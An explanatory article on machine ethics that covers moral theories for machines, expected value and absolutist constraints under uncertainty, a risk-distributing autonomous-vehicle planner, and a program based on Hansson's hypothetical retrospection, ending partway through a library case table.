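# Uncertainty, planning and moral perception in machine ethics

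## Machine ethics and the three assumptions of its simplest systems

Machine ethics is the study of how a machine can take moral considerations into account when it decides what to do. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy. Its first publications appeared in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes the field's aim as making sure that machines behave acceptably toward the people who use them, and perhaps toward other machines.

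Machine ethics is a different subject from the ethics of how people use machines. If a care home buys robots with cameras, the ethics of use covers whether the home may film its residents, who may watch the recordings and who pays when a robot breaks someone's wrist, while machine ethics covers what the robot should do when a resident refuses her pills. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry made the same distinction between AI systems as objects that people make and use and AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, overlaps with machine ethics, but *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that it concentrates less on ethics as such.

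### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Much of the field borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor described an implicit ethical agent as a machine whose designers have built moral considerations, usually safety or security, into the way it works. A cash machine has to give out the right amount of money, and an airliner carries a device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. Neither contains any representation of honesty or of the value of life. An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's phrase, acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. It can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what it should do, including when principles conflict.

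Moor's scale has two further kinds, one at each end. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions happen to help or harm someone, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor advised researchers to aim for the explicit kind because he thought implicit agency was too modest a goal and full agency too ambitious.

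Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepted that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, objected that Moor never defines a moral agent, so people can argue about whether an autopilot is an agent at all. For most purposes, a system can be roughly classed as explicit if it contains a moral principle that someone can read, question and replace.

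### Three families of moral theory

Programmers usually take that principle from a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers commonly sort these theories into three families. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate them with a scene in which teenagers are harassing an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid.

Consequentialist theories judge an act by its results, and the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Utilitarianism is the best-known example. On this view, the woman did right because the pain and humiliation she spared the man outweigh the amusement she denied the teenagers.

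Duty-based (deontological) theories judge an act by whether it follows the moral rules or duties that apply to it. On this view, the woman did right because people have a duty to help those in distress.

Virtue ethics is based on character, and defines the right act as what a person with good moral dispositions would do. On this view, the woman's act was right because it showed benevolence and courage.

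Consequences and duties have proved much easier to program than character. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines and found none that used virtue ethics alone. Zhong and colleagues describe several later attempts but still call the use of virtues rare.

### A system that judges one action

The simplest explicit system handles a single decision, as follows.

1. A programmer lists the actions open to the machine.
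2. For each action, the programmer writes down the effects it will have.
3. The programmer adds moral labels: a number for how good or bad each effect is, and a mark on any action that breaks a duty.
4. The program applies a principle to the labels.
5. For each action, the program returns "permitted" or "forbidden".

For example, a home-care robot might enter the kitchen and find the resident lying on the floor. The resident once made the robot's operators promise never to involve the family. The input might look like this, with invented figures.

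| Action | Known effect | Value of effect | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | A crew treats the person within half an hour | +4 | None |
| Call the daughter | She drives over and helps after an hour | +2 | Promise not to involve the family |
| Carry on cleaning | The person stays on the floor | −4 | Duty to help |

A consequentialist principle could permit an action only if no other action on the list has a higher value. A duty-based principle could permit any action that breaks no duty. Both permit only calling an ambulance. If the daughter lived next door and could arrive in two minutes, raising the value of calling her to +5, the consequentialist principle would permit only that call, but the duty-based principle would still forbid it.

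Real systems have worked much like this. Zhong and colleagues describe a home service robot from 2017 that follows Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself). The robot scores each possible action from −5 to 5 under each law, adds the three scores and performs the action with the highest total. In the published example, it uses a stored table of facts about the family's health to decide whether to carry out someone's food order.

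Other systems check actions proposed by another part of the machine. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. When the weapon's planning software proposes a lethal action, the governor collects evidence about the situation in logical form and compares it with a set of prohibitions and obligations. If the action violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release point that minimize collateral damage while maximizing the chance of hitting the target.

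### The three assumptions

The table above for the kitchen robot rests on three assumptions: that the effects of each action are certain, that each choice can be judged on its own, and that someone has already said which facts matter. All three assumptions fail in a real kitchen.

Start with certainty. The ambulance might take ten minutes or fifty. The person might have a broken hip, in which case the call is worth a great deal, or might be feeling under the cooker for a lost earring, in which case the crew wastes half an hour that someone else needed. A programmer could list several possible effects for each action and give each one a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is. But the principle in step 4 takes one value per action, and now there is a spread of them. (The usual way to turn the spread back into one number is expected value, which multiplies each value by its probability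 and adds up the results.)

The second assumption is hard to maintain when an action's value depends on what the robot does next. A programmer would struggle to assign a number to asking "Are you hurt?", because the question does not get anybody off the floor and its worth depends on how the robot uses the answer. Similarly, calling an ambulance achieves little if the front door is locked and the robot leaves it locked.

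A state is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next, such as whether the person on the floor is conscious and whether the door is locked. An action leads from one state to another. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, such as asking the person how they are, calling an ambulance and then unlocking the door. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. For example, a policy could have the robot offer a hand if the person says they are fine, but call an ambulance and unlock the door if they are in pain or do not answer. Unlike a robot following this policy, one following the plan would call the ambulance even after hearing about the earring. The one-action system cannot assess plans or policies because it receives only a list of single actions.

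The third assumption, that the morally relevant facts are already listed, is easier to miss because the programmer lists them before the program runs. A camera delivers a grid of coloured points, but the table starts from a person who needs help and a promise that counts against one of the options. The programmer had to decide that a body at floor level matters and the pattern of the tiles does not, that a yoga mat under the body changes the case, and that an overturned chair changes it back. The programmer also cannot list everything. If the person is undressed and the robot is streaming video to a relative's phone, privacy is at stake, but the table has no column for it and the program still returns "permitted". Picking out such facts, or moral perception, is a different ability from reasoning about them once they are listed. In 2009 Moor thought that computers' lack of common-sense knowledge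 was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, since they worked well in well-defined domains and poorly in open ones.

Repairing one assumption does little for the other two. Perfectly accurate odds on the ambulance's arrival would not reveal that the video stream matters.

### How far implemented systems still rely on them

Neither of the two main surveys counted how many systems make each assumption, so the evidence is indirect. The best figures are on how systems get their facts. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the machines in their sample processed input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input in some way. Only 34% used sensor data, including data from simulated sensors. The sample also includes systems that existed only as detailed descriptions, so these figures probably make the field look more advanced than it is.

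On uncertain effects, the same survey found logical reasoning to be the most common technique and probabilistic reasoning among the least popular. Just one of the 48 machines, a 2005 design for a home-care robot, relied on probabilistic reasoning alone. These counts somewhat understate the use of probability in the field. Jeremy, one of the earliest programs, used probabilities, but its user had to estimate how likely each person was to feel pleasure or displeasure from each action. A 2016 system, which Tolmeijer and colleagues file under learning, used a version of the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under chance. Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that this system's designer still has to write the function that defines which results are ethically good.

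Five years later, Zhong and colleagues found that logic-based systems depended on people in much the same way. They report that someone has to encode all the relevant information in formal terms, which at present can only be done by hand. The food-ordering robot works only in simple cases where someone has stated the consequences in advance. A few robots do better by simulating what will happen after each action. Dennis and Fisher describe one that predicts the movements of nearby people so that it can intercept someone walking into danger. Its predictions depend on simplified assumptions about where people are going. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation would help much in judging a threat to someone's free will or to privacy within a family.

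Researchers have also begun to drop the second assumption. Zhong and colleagues cite work from 2020 that applies several moral principles to entire plans, and work from 2024 that computes a "goodness" value for a plan. Both take the underlying numerical values as given. Researchers who relax one assumption usually seem to keep another so that the problem stays manageable. Dennis and Fisher saw something similar in the governor and two other well-known systems, whose published case studies either used very simple methods of gathering evidence or relied on an "oracle", a stand-in that gives the system its facts in the right form. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of its research, and its test scenarios supplied the relevant information at the start.

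Some systems that learn from examples accept situations described in ordinary English instead of hand-coded ones, but the person writing the description still chooses which facts to include. Delphi, a 2021 model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements, works this way. Zhong and colleagues report that users could get particular verdicts from Delphi by changing the wording.

It is hard to say how well these systems work, even when their assumptions hold. Of the papers in the 2025 survey that directly program a moral theory, nearly half contain no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues also repeat a list of challenges that Bruce McLaren drew up in 2006, and they judge that many of them persist. One is the difficulty of computing anything without simplifying assumptions.

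### Outcome uncertainty and moral uncertainty

McLaren's list also includes the lack of agreement on the best ethical theory. This is a problem of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct. Not knowing when the ambulance will arrive is instead a problem of outcome uncertainty, where the result of an action is unknown, whether or not anyone can put probabilities on the possible results.

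Both kinds of uncertainty can arise over the call to the daughter. Whether she is at home is an outcome uncertainty, which a motion sensor in her hallway might resolve. Suppose the sensor shows that she is in, and she is certain to arrive within two minutes. The consequentialist principle now permits only the call to her, the duty-based principle forbids it, and no further fact about the daughter will settle which principle to follow. Expert knowledge may not settle it either, since even experts can rationally disagree about a dilemma, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note. In the one-action system, the programmer chooses a principle at step 4, and the program returns the same "permitted" or "forbidden" however unsure the programmer was about the choice.

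## Judging an action whose outcome is uncertain

Suppose the home-care robot estimates a 70% chance that the person on the kitchen floor is hurt and a 30% chance that they are looking for an earring. An ambulance is worth +4 if they are hurt. If they are not, it is worth −1, for the crew's wasted time. The expected value of calling is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1), or 2.5. The general formula is:

EV(A) = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

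An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule of expected value is to choose the action with the highest expected value. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), most machine ethics systems either assume that effects are certain or use this rule.

### The three-drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the classic example in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Relief might be worth 80, a cure 100 and John's death −1000.

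| Drug | If B is the cure (probability 0.5) | If C is the cure (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Drug A has by far the highest expected value, even though Jill is certain that it is not the best drug. She would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure for B to have a higher expected value than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses less extreme values, 90 for relief and −100 for death, and A's expected value is still higher, by 90 to 0.

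Jackson argued against the rule that people in doubt should do whatever is most likely to be best. The rule fails because it ignores how much is lost if the guess is wrong. B and C each have a 50% chance of being best and A has none, so if Jill followed the rule, she would pick B or C and have a 50% chance of killing John.

The case also illustrates two senses of "ought". In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug will in fact cure John. In the evidence-based sense, she ought to prescribe A. Blame depends on the evidence, so Jill would still deserve criticism if she gambled on B and it cured John. Some philosophers add a subjective sense, based on what the person actually believes. If Jill had convinced herself, against all the trial results, that B would almost certainly cure John, she ought in this sense to prescribe B, even though her evidence still favoured A.

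People usually write a machine's rules in terms of the facts, but the machine has only evidence about those facts. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that answers calls from three patients without knowing what each one needs. A call might be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. The robot's moral and legal norms specify what it ought to do given the patients' actual needs, but the robot has only a probability for each possible need. Someone therefore has to turn "save the patient who is dying" into a rule about patients who may be dying.

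### Why use expected value at all

Expected value also has more general support. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved that if judgements about what is permissible satisfy certain conditions, then numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the permissible actions are exactly those with the highest expected value. One condition is the sure-thing principle. For example, if the robot ought to call an ambulance when the person's hip is broken, and ought to call when it isn't, then it ought to call even if it doesn't know whether the hip is broken. Another condition is continuity, which requires a forbidden option to stay forbidden when its probabilities change very slightly.

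The numbers in this result, called utilities, represent how strong the reasons are to bring about an outcome, so non-consequentialists can use them too. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes some further, practical advantages. The method covers cases nobody has considered in advance, where human intuitions about risk are notoriously unreliable. It also helps people who disagree work out whether their dispute is over a value, a probability or one of the conditions.

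### Small harms, large harms and the people who bear them

Kolker and colleagues raise the common objection that if an injury has a value of −10 and a death has a value of −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which does not match most people's intuitions. Changing the value of a death to −10,000 does not solve the problem, because a thousand injuries would then be as bad as one death.

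A defender can reply that the formula only needs one value for each whole outcome, so injuries don't have to add up linearly. Suppose the first injury counts for −10 and each further injury for eight-ninths as much as the one before. Ten injuries then come to about −62, and the total never goes below −90, so one death is always worse than any number of injuries. But the hundredth person injured then counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a point. A robot with these values would also prefer a coin toss between a hundred people injured and nobody injured (−45) to ten people injured for certain (−62). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of recklessness, when outcomes are already near the bottom of the scale, among the known drawbacks of putting limits on value.

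Another objection to expected value is that it ignores who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. Consider two routes for a delivery van, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. On the first route, the person at risk is the driver, who knows the danger and is paid to accept it. On the second, it is a child at a bus stop. The two routes have the same expected value if every death counts equally. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the risk is part of a fair social system for distributing risks and that person benefits from the system. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not explain what makes a risk part of such a system.

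The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "A child dies who never agreed to the risk" can have a lower value than "a driver dies at work". This handles the two routes, but it works less well for near misses. If the van races past the bus stop and hits nobody, many people would say that the driver still wronged the child by gambling with the child's life. If so, the value of the outcome "nobody is hurt" depends on how likely a death was, which standard expected value does not allow. A defender of expected value has to either deny that harmless recklessness wrongs anyone or change the theory.

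People also differ in how much risk they will accept, and it is unclear how much this should matter to someone deciding for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that can either cut air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, or cut fatal traffic accidents, which would add three. A cautious citizen might prefer cutting accidents because it protects against a rare disaster. Lara Buchak argues that anyone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to be more careful with other people's lives than they would be themselves.

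### When nobody knows the probabilities

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, which are sometimes unavailable. Baum and colleagues assume that their hospital robot has justified probabilities, perhaps from past records, and leave other cases to future research. A robot in a newly opened ward, for example, would have no records to draw on.

One response is maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jill can apply it without knowing any probabilities. The worst result of A is 80 and the worst result of either B or C is −1000, so she prescribes A. But maximin ignores probabilities even when they are available. If a fourth drug cured everyone except one patient in ten million, whom it killed, Jill would still have to prescribe A.

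A less drastic response is to use imprecise probabilities. The decision-maker considers every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open, rather than a single one, so each action has a range of expected values. Suppose Jill's evidence supports any probability from 0.3 to 0.99 that B is the cure. The expected value of B then ranges from −670 to +89, while A stays at 80. B is better than A only at the very top of the range.

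Philosophers disagree about what Jill should do given such a range of probabilities. On one view, there is no fact about which drug has the higher expected value, and so no fact about what she ought to do. A more permissive view allows her to choose B because at least one probability in the range favours it. But if the range is wide enough, this view permits almost anything. Under a cautious rule, she compares the lowest expected value of each drug, which is 80 for A and −670 for B, and so chooses A. If the range ran from 0 to 1, this rule would give the same answer as maximin.

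The cautious rule seems the most sensible of these for a machine that could kill someone, but like the permissive view, it depends on where the range ends. If the top of Jill's range were 0.98 instead of 0.99, B would reach only 78 and even the permissive view would forbid it. A set of probabilities also doesn't help with an outcome that nobody has thought of. Maximin has the same problem, because it takes into account only the worst of the listed outcomes.

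### What a constraint says about a chance of breaking it

Baum and colleagues also worry about a case in which their robot is in a room with a patient who needs resuscitating. The robot has enough power to do this but not to get back to its charger afterwards. Suppose two more emergencies could occur later, each with a probability of 0.9. Charging now would save 1.8 lives on average and resuscitating would save one, so expected value favours leaving the dying patient. Baum and colleagues hold that designers should not build a robot that would do this, mainly because people who saw it leave would not trust it. A consequentialist could include the loss of trust in the calculation, but Baum and colleagues want firmer guarantees, from explicit principles that rule some actions out.

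A moral constraint is a rule that forbids an option unless its benefits pass a high threshold or, if the constraint is absolute, whatever its benefits. "Never kill an innocent person" is an absolute constraint. It is easy to apply when the facts are known, but almost any action has some chance of killing somebody. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that theories with absolute constraints have no good way of dealing with such chances.

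On the simplest reading, a constraint forbids any action that has some chance of violating it. This would rule out driving a friend to the airport, since the driver might hit a pedestrian, and probably every other action too. Forbidding only actions that are certain to violate the constraint is no better, because Jill could then prescribe B, which has a 50% chance of killing John.

A natural response is to set a threshold, such as forbidding any action with a 5% or higher chance of killing an innocent person. Nobody has a principled reason for choosing 5% over 4% or 6%, but the arbitrariness may be tolerable, as it is with speed limits. Jackson and Smith's main argument is a more serious objection to thresholds.

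Jackson and Smith imagine two skiers on separate paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who has no idea of the danger. Suppose that each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent, and that the marksman may not act if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%. The marksman may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the marksman may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would avoid this result, but Jackson and Smith can change the story so that one bullet kills both skiers. The threshold forbids that shot, because it is a single act with a 7.8% risk. Whether the marksman may save both groups would then depend on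 whether it takes one bullet or two, which is hard to believe.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, and the pair is not a further person with rights of its own, so the marksman may shoot both with one bullet or two. This works for the skiers, but Lee-Stronach shows that the difficulty returns with a single patient who has three life-threatening conditions. If each treatment has a 4% chance of harming her, all three together have a chance of about 11.5%, and that whole risk falls on one person. Michael Huemer objected that the reply also favours spreading risk across more people. It would allow someone to expose a thousand people to a 4.9% chance of death, which would kill 49 of them on average, to avoid exposing one person to 5.1%.

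Patrick Hawley, also writing in 2008, suggested a two-step rule: first eliminate every option whose risk is above the threshold, then choose among the rest. Lee-Stronach tests this on thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B. The wrong drug harms a patient. The doctor's threshold is a generous 95% chance of harming someone, and a second constraint forbids giving any patient a drug that is more likely to harm them than an alternative. Giving everyone A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, so Hawley's first step eliminates it. Giving everyone B is far riskier, and giving some patients A and others B breaks the second constraint. No option remains, although a doctor who cared about the patients would obviously give all of them A.

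The remaining reading drops the cut-off and multiplies the penalty for a violation by its probability. If killing an innocent person counts for −1000, a 4% chance of doing so counts for −40. This is expected value again, with a large penalty for the forbidden act. Small risks can be worth taking, and nobody has to choose a cut-off. But if each life saved counts for +1, the calculation favors killing one innocent person to save 1,001 others, so this reading suits only someone who accepts that constraints can be overridden.

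An absolutist can make the penalty for a violation effectively infinite by comparing actions first on their chance of a violation and using everything else only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexicographic rule. It comes close to forbidding any chance of a violation, since an agent following it must reduce the risk from one in a billion to one in two billion even if that means losing a city.

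The more promising option is to cap the value of the benefits. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and that killing an innocent person still counts for −1000. No number of lives saved can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but an action with a less than 10% chance of doing so can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake. Most absolutists seem to want roughly this combination.

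The skier case is still a problem. Let the value of saving *n* lives be 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so that ten lives are worth 65 and twenty are worth 88. Shooting one skier gains 65 with an expected disvalue of 40, for a net value of 25. Shooting both gains 88 with an expected disvalue of 80, for a net value of 8. The marksman should therefore shoot one skier and leave the second group to the avalanche, although shooting the second skier would have been right if the first group had never gone skiing. Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar, who defend this kind of approach, acknowledge that it needs a principled account of whether to judge actions one at a time or in sequence.

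Lee-Stronach's broader answer to Jackson and Smith is that their argument applies to few real theories. It concerns theories that forbid an action regardless of the alternatives, and he agrees that no adequate rule for risky cases can do this. He thinks that most so-called absolutists can instead make the prohibition depend on what else the person could do. A doctor could then give all thirty patients drug A because every other course is more likely to cause harm. Jackson and Smith would presumably reply that this is no longer absolutism, since they cite Kant and the Catholic tradition as forbidding certain acts whatever the alternatives. Whatever the view is called, a programmer who writes a constraint that ignores the alternatives can leave a machine with no permitted action.

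### A planner that spreads risk among road users

Automated vehicles face this problem many times a second, because every path down a busy street puts someone at risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) presents a planner that combines several of the ideas above. At each time step, the planner does the following.

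1. It generates many possible trajectories, which are paths with speeds attached.
2. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user.
3. It sorts the trajectories into levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
4. From the highest level available, it picks the trajectory with the lowest cost.

Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They fitted the harm formula to American crash records and deliberately left out property damage, age, gender and other personal characteristics.

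The planner rejects any trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, provided at least one other does not. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner picks the best of them on risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort. The planner therefore always has an option, whereas Hawley's rule left none for the doctor with thirty patients.

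The cost of each acceptable trajectory accounts for risk, travel time and comfort, and the risk term combines four principles. The Bayes principle minimises the average risk across all road users, which is an expected-value criterion. The equality principle penalises differences in risk between them. The maximin principle penalises the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely, although an exponent can reduce its influence. The responsibility principle discounts the risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but always by less than 100%, so the risk to them still counts.

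The equality principle can change a decision. In an invented example, a car can either pass a cyclist closely or swing out toward oncoming traffic.

| Path | Risk to car's occupants | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference in risk | Sum of last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0050 | 0.008 | 0.0130 |
| Wide | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.0055 | 0.001 | 0.0065 |

On average risk alone, the close path wins narrowly. With equal weight on equality, the wide path wins easily, and the people in the car take on some of the danger. (The example assumes that the worst possible harm is the same on both paths and that nobody has broken a rule.)

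Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some based on recordings of real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish one did, and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The total harm to other road users in simulated crashes was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were few crashes.

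In the test, the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility principle. They gave the principles equal weights only as an example and did not propose a maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should decide. They also admit that judgements of responsibility can go wrong, because software may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

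Later work has questioned both the principles and the measure of risk. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict in certain scenarios. A weighted sum always produces an answer in such conflicts, but that answer depends on the weights, which nobody has justified yet. Another planner avoids weights by using a lexicographic rule, which ranks road users and reduces collision risk for each in order of priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes both designs and argues that research on rare emergencies can distract from everyday choices such as how much distance to keep.

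Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that Geisslinger's planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the planner calculates a low risk because it has the car's exact path. The other driver doesn't know that path and may have good reason to be alarmed. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates the risk as each other road user would see it, then ran it in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting counted only risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting counted only risk from everyone else's, and the collective setting averaged the two.

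Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Pure altruism did worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one when they could not. The study compared settings of the same planner, so it does not establish how Geisslinger's planner would have performed. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage.

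## Hypothetical retrospection: defending a choice from each possible outcome

*Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, proposes that people imagine looking back on a choice from each possible outcome, and choose something they could defend from all of them. Hansson wanted a method whose verdicts people would still accept after an accident. He argues that expected value is an unstable guide because people accept the calculation beforehand and abandon it once something terrible has happened. After a fatal accident, for example, a company rarely says that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy with the highest expected value. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. Computer scientists later built a program from the version of the method in Hansson's book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

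### Looking back before choosing

Hansson calls each way that events could unfold after a choice a branch. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the options and the main branches that could follow each one.
2. For each option, look for the moments in those branches at which it would be hardest to defend.
3. From each of those moments, ask whether the choice was morally acceptable given what the decision-maker knew when making it.
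4. Choose an option that is acceptable from every such moment.

Jill, the doctor with three drugs, can use hypothetical retrospection without any arithmetic. If she prescribes drug B and it kills John, she can't defend her choice, because she knew that B had an even chance of killing him and that A was safe. If she prescribes A and John is left with a mild rash, she can defend her choice by pointing out that B could have killed him.

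Hypothetical retrospection differs from trying to avoid regret. Someone who declines to put their savings into a risky company may regret it when the company booms, but still think they made the right decision. Several philosophers had already rejected regret as a guide for similar reasons. John Rawls wrote that a rational person acts so as never to need to blame himself, and Bernard Williams objected that Rawls had ignored how people's preferences change. Lloyd Humberstone and Paul Weirich each argued that it can be rational to do something one knows one will regret. Hansson accepts these criticisms and tries to avoid them in his method. The imagined judge knows how things turned out but may use only the information available at the time of the choice, and applies the decision-maker's present moral values rather than any they may hold later.

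The judge may also appeal to branches that did not happen. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If the alarm never goes off, the owner can still defend the choice by pointing to the branches in which it would have saved lives. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system, but he can defend his choice on the grounds that a fire was improbable and the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible.

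Hansson admits that such replies rarely succeed completely after a serious accident. Precautions good enough to make the accident defensible might cost so much that they would be indefensible in the more likely branches where nothing goes wrong. When no option is acceptable from every branch, he recommends identifying each option's most serious possible moral failing and choosing the option whose worst failing is least serious. This resembles maximin, but the decision-maker takes probabilities into account when judging how serious a failing is.

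The search for branches has to stop somewhere. Hansson thinks the differences between options usually fade as the future becomes more uncertain, so there is little reason to look far ahead. He also asks the chooser to compare options at a point when the same things are known about each. For example, someone choosing between €10,000 in a month and a lottery ticket that pays out in a year should imagine looking back a year from now, when the result of the draw is known.

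### The machine version

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned the procedure into a program for single decisions. A programmer supplies the actions, the branches that could follow each one and their probabilities. The probabilities can be approximate terms such as "probable", which stands for 75%, plus or minus 12 points.

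For every branch, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led, with a certain probability, to this outcome. Each argument stands unless an argument for a different action defeats it. An argument from outcome X attacks an argument from outcome Y if the answer to both of these "critical questions" is yes:

1. Did Y violate a moral theory or principle that X did not?
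2. Was a violation more probable under the action that led to Y than under the action that led to X?

The first question identifies outcomes that give someone grounds for complaint. The second lets the decision-maker reply that the alternative was no safer. Under a utilitarian theory, the first question is whether X had a higher value than Y, and the second is whether X's action had a higher expected value than Y's.

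An action's non-acceptability is the probability that it leads to an outcome whose argument is attacked, summed over the moral theories in use. The program chooses the action with the lowest non-acceptability. A score of zero means the action is defensible from every listed outcome. Kolker and colleagues introduced the term in their 2025 paper, which extended the method from single actions to policies. The 2023 version instead maximises the probability of outcomes whose arguments are not attacked, and it counts each outcome once even if its argument is attacked under several theories.

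The 2025 paper illustrates the method with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. Suppose, using invented values, that the beauty product is worth 1, saving lives is worth 100 and failed research is worth 0. The expected value of research is then 50.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Does an argument for the other action attack it? |
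|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty product | Product on sale | 1 | Yes: research could have saved lives and had a higher expected value |
| Research | Drug saves lives | 0.5 | No: this is the best outcome |
| Research | Research fails | 0.5 | No: the product would have been better, but its expected value was lower |

The beauty product has a non-acceptability of 1 and the research has 0, so the company should do the research. If the research fails, the company can say that it took a good risk and would do so again.

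Expected value also recommends this. With a single utilitarian theory, the action with the highest expected value is safe from attack because the answer to the second question is always no. Any action with a lower expected value has at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, so it always faces an attack. Ties aside, the two methods therefore choose the same action. With a single rule, the program likewise chooses whichever action is least likely to break it. The program can reach a new verdict only when it has more than one theory or principle to apply.

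### The library case

Kolker and colleagues tested the 2023 program on an imaginary university library run by a machine. A student logs on the night before a test. The other students began revising a month earlier, and library records show that they all borrowed the same book. The library can recommend the book or ignore the records. Recommending it uses the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they will find out. If the library recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%.

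The researchers ran the case with five sets of moral considerations.

| What counts morally | Non-acceptability of recommending | Non-acceptability of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0 | 0.7 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0 | 0.7 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | Above 0 | 0 | Ignore |
| Others finding out, which outweighs any number of passes | Above 0 | 0 | Ignore |
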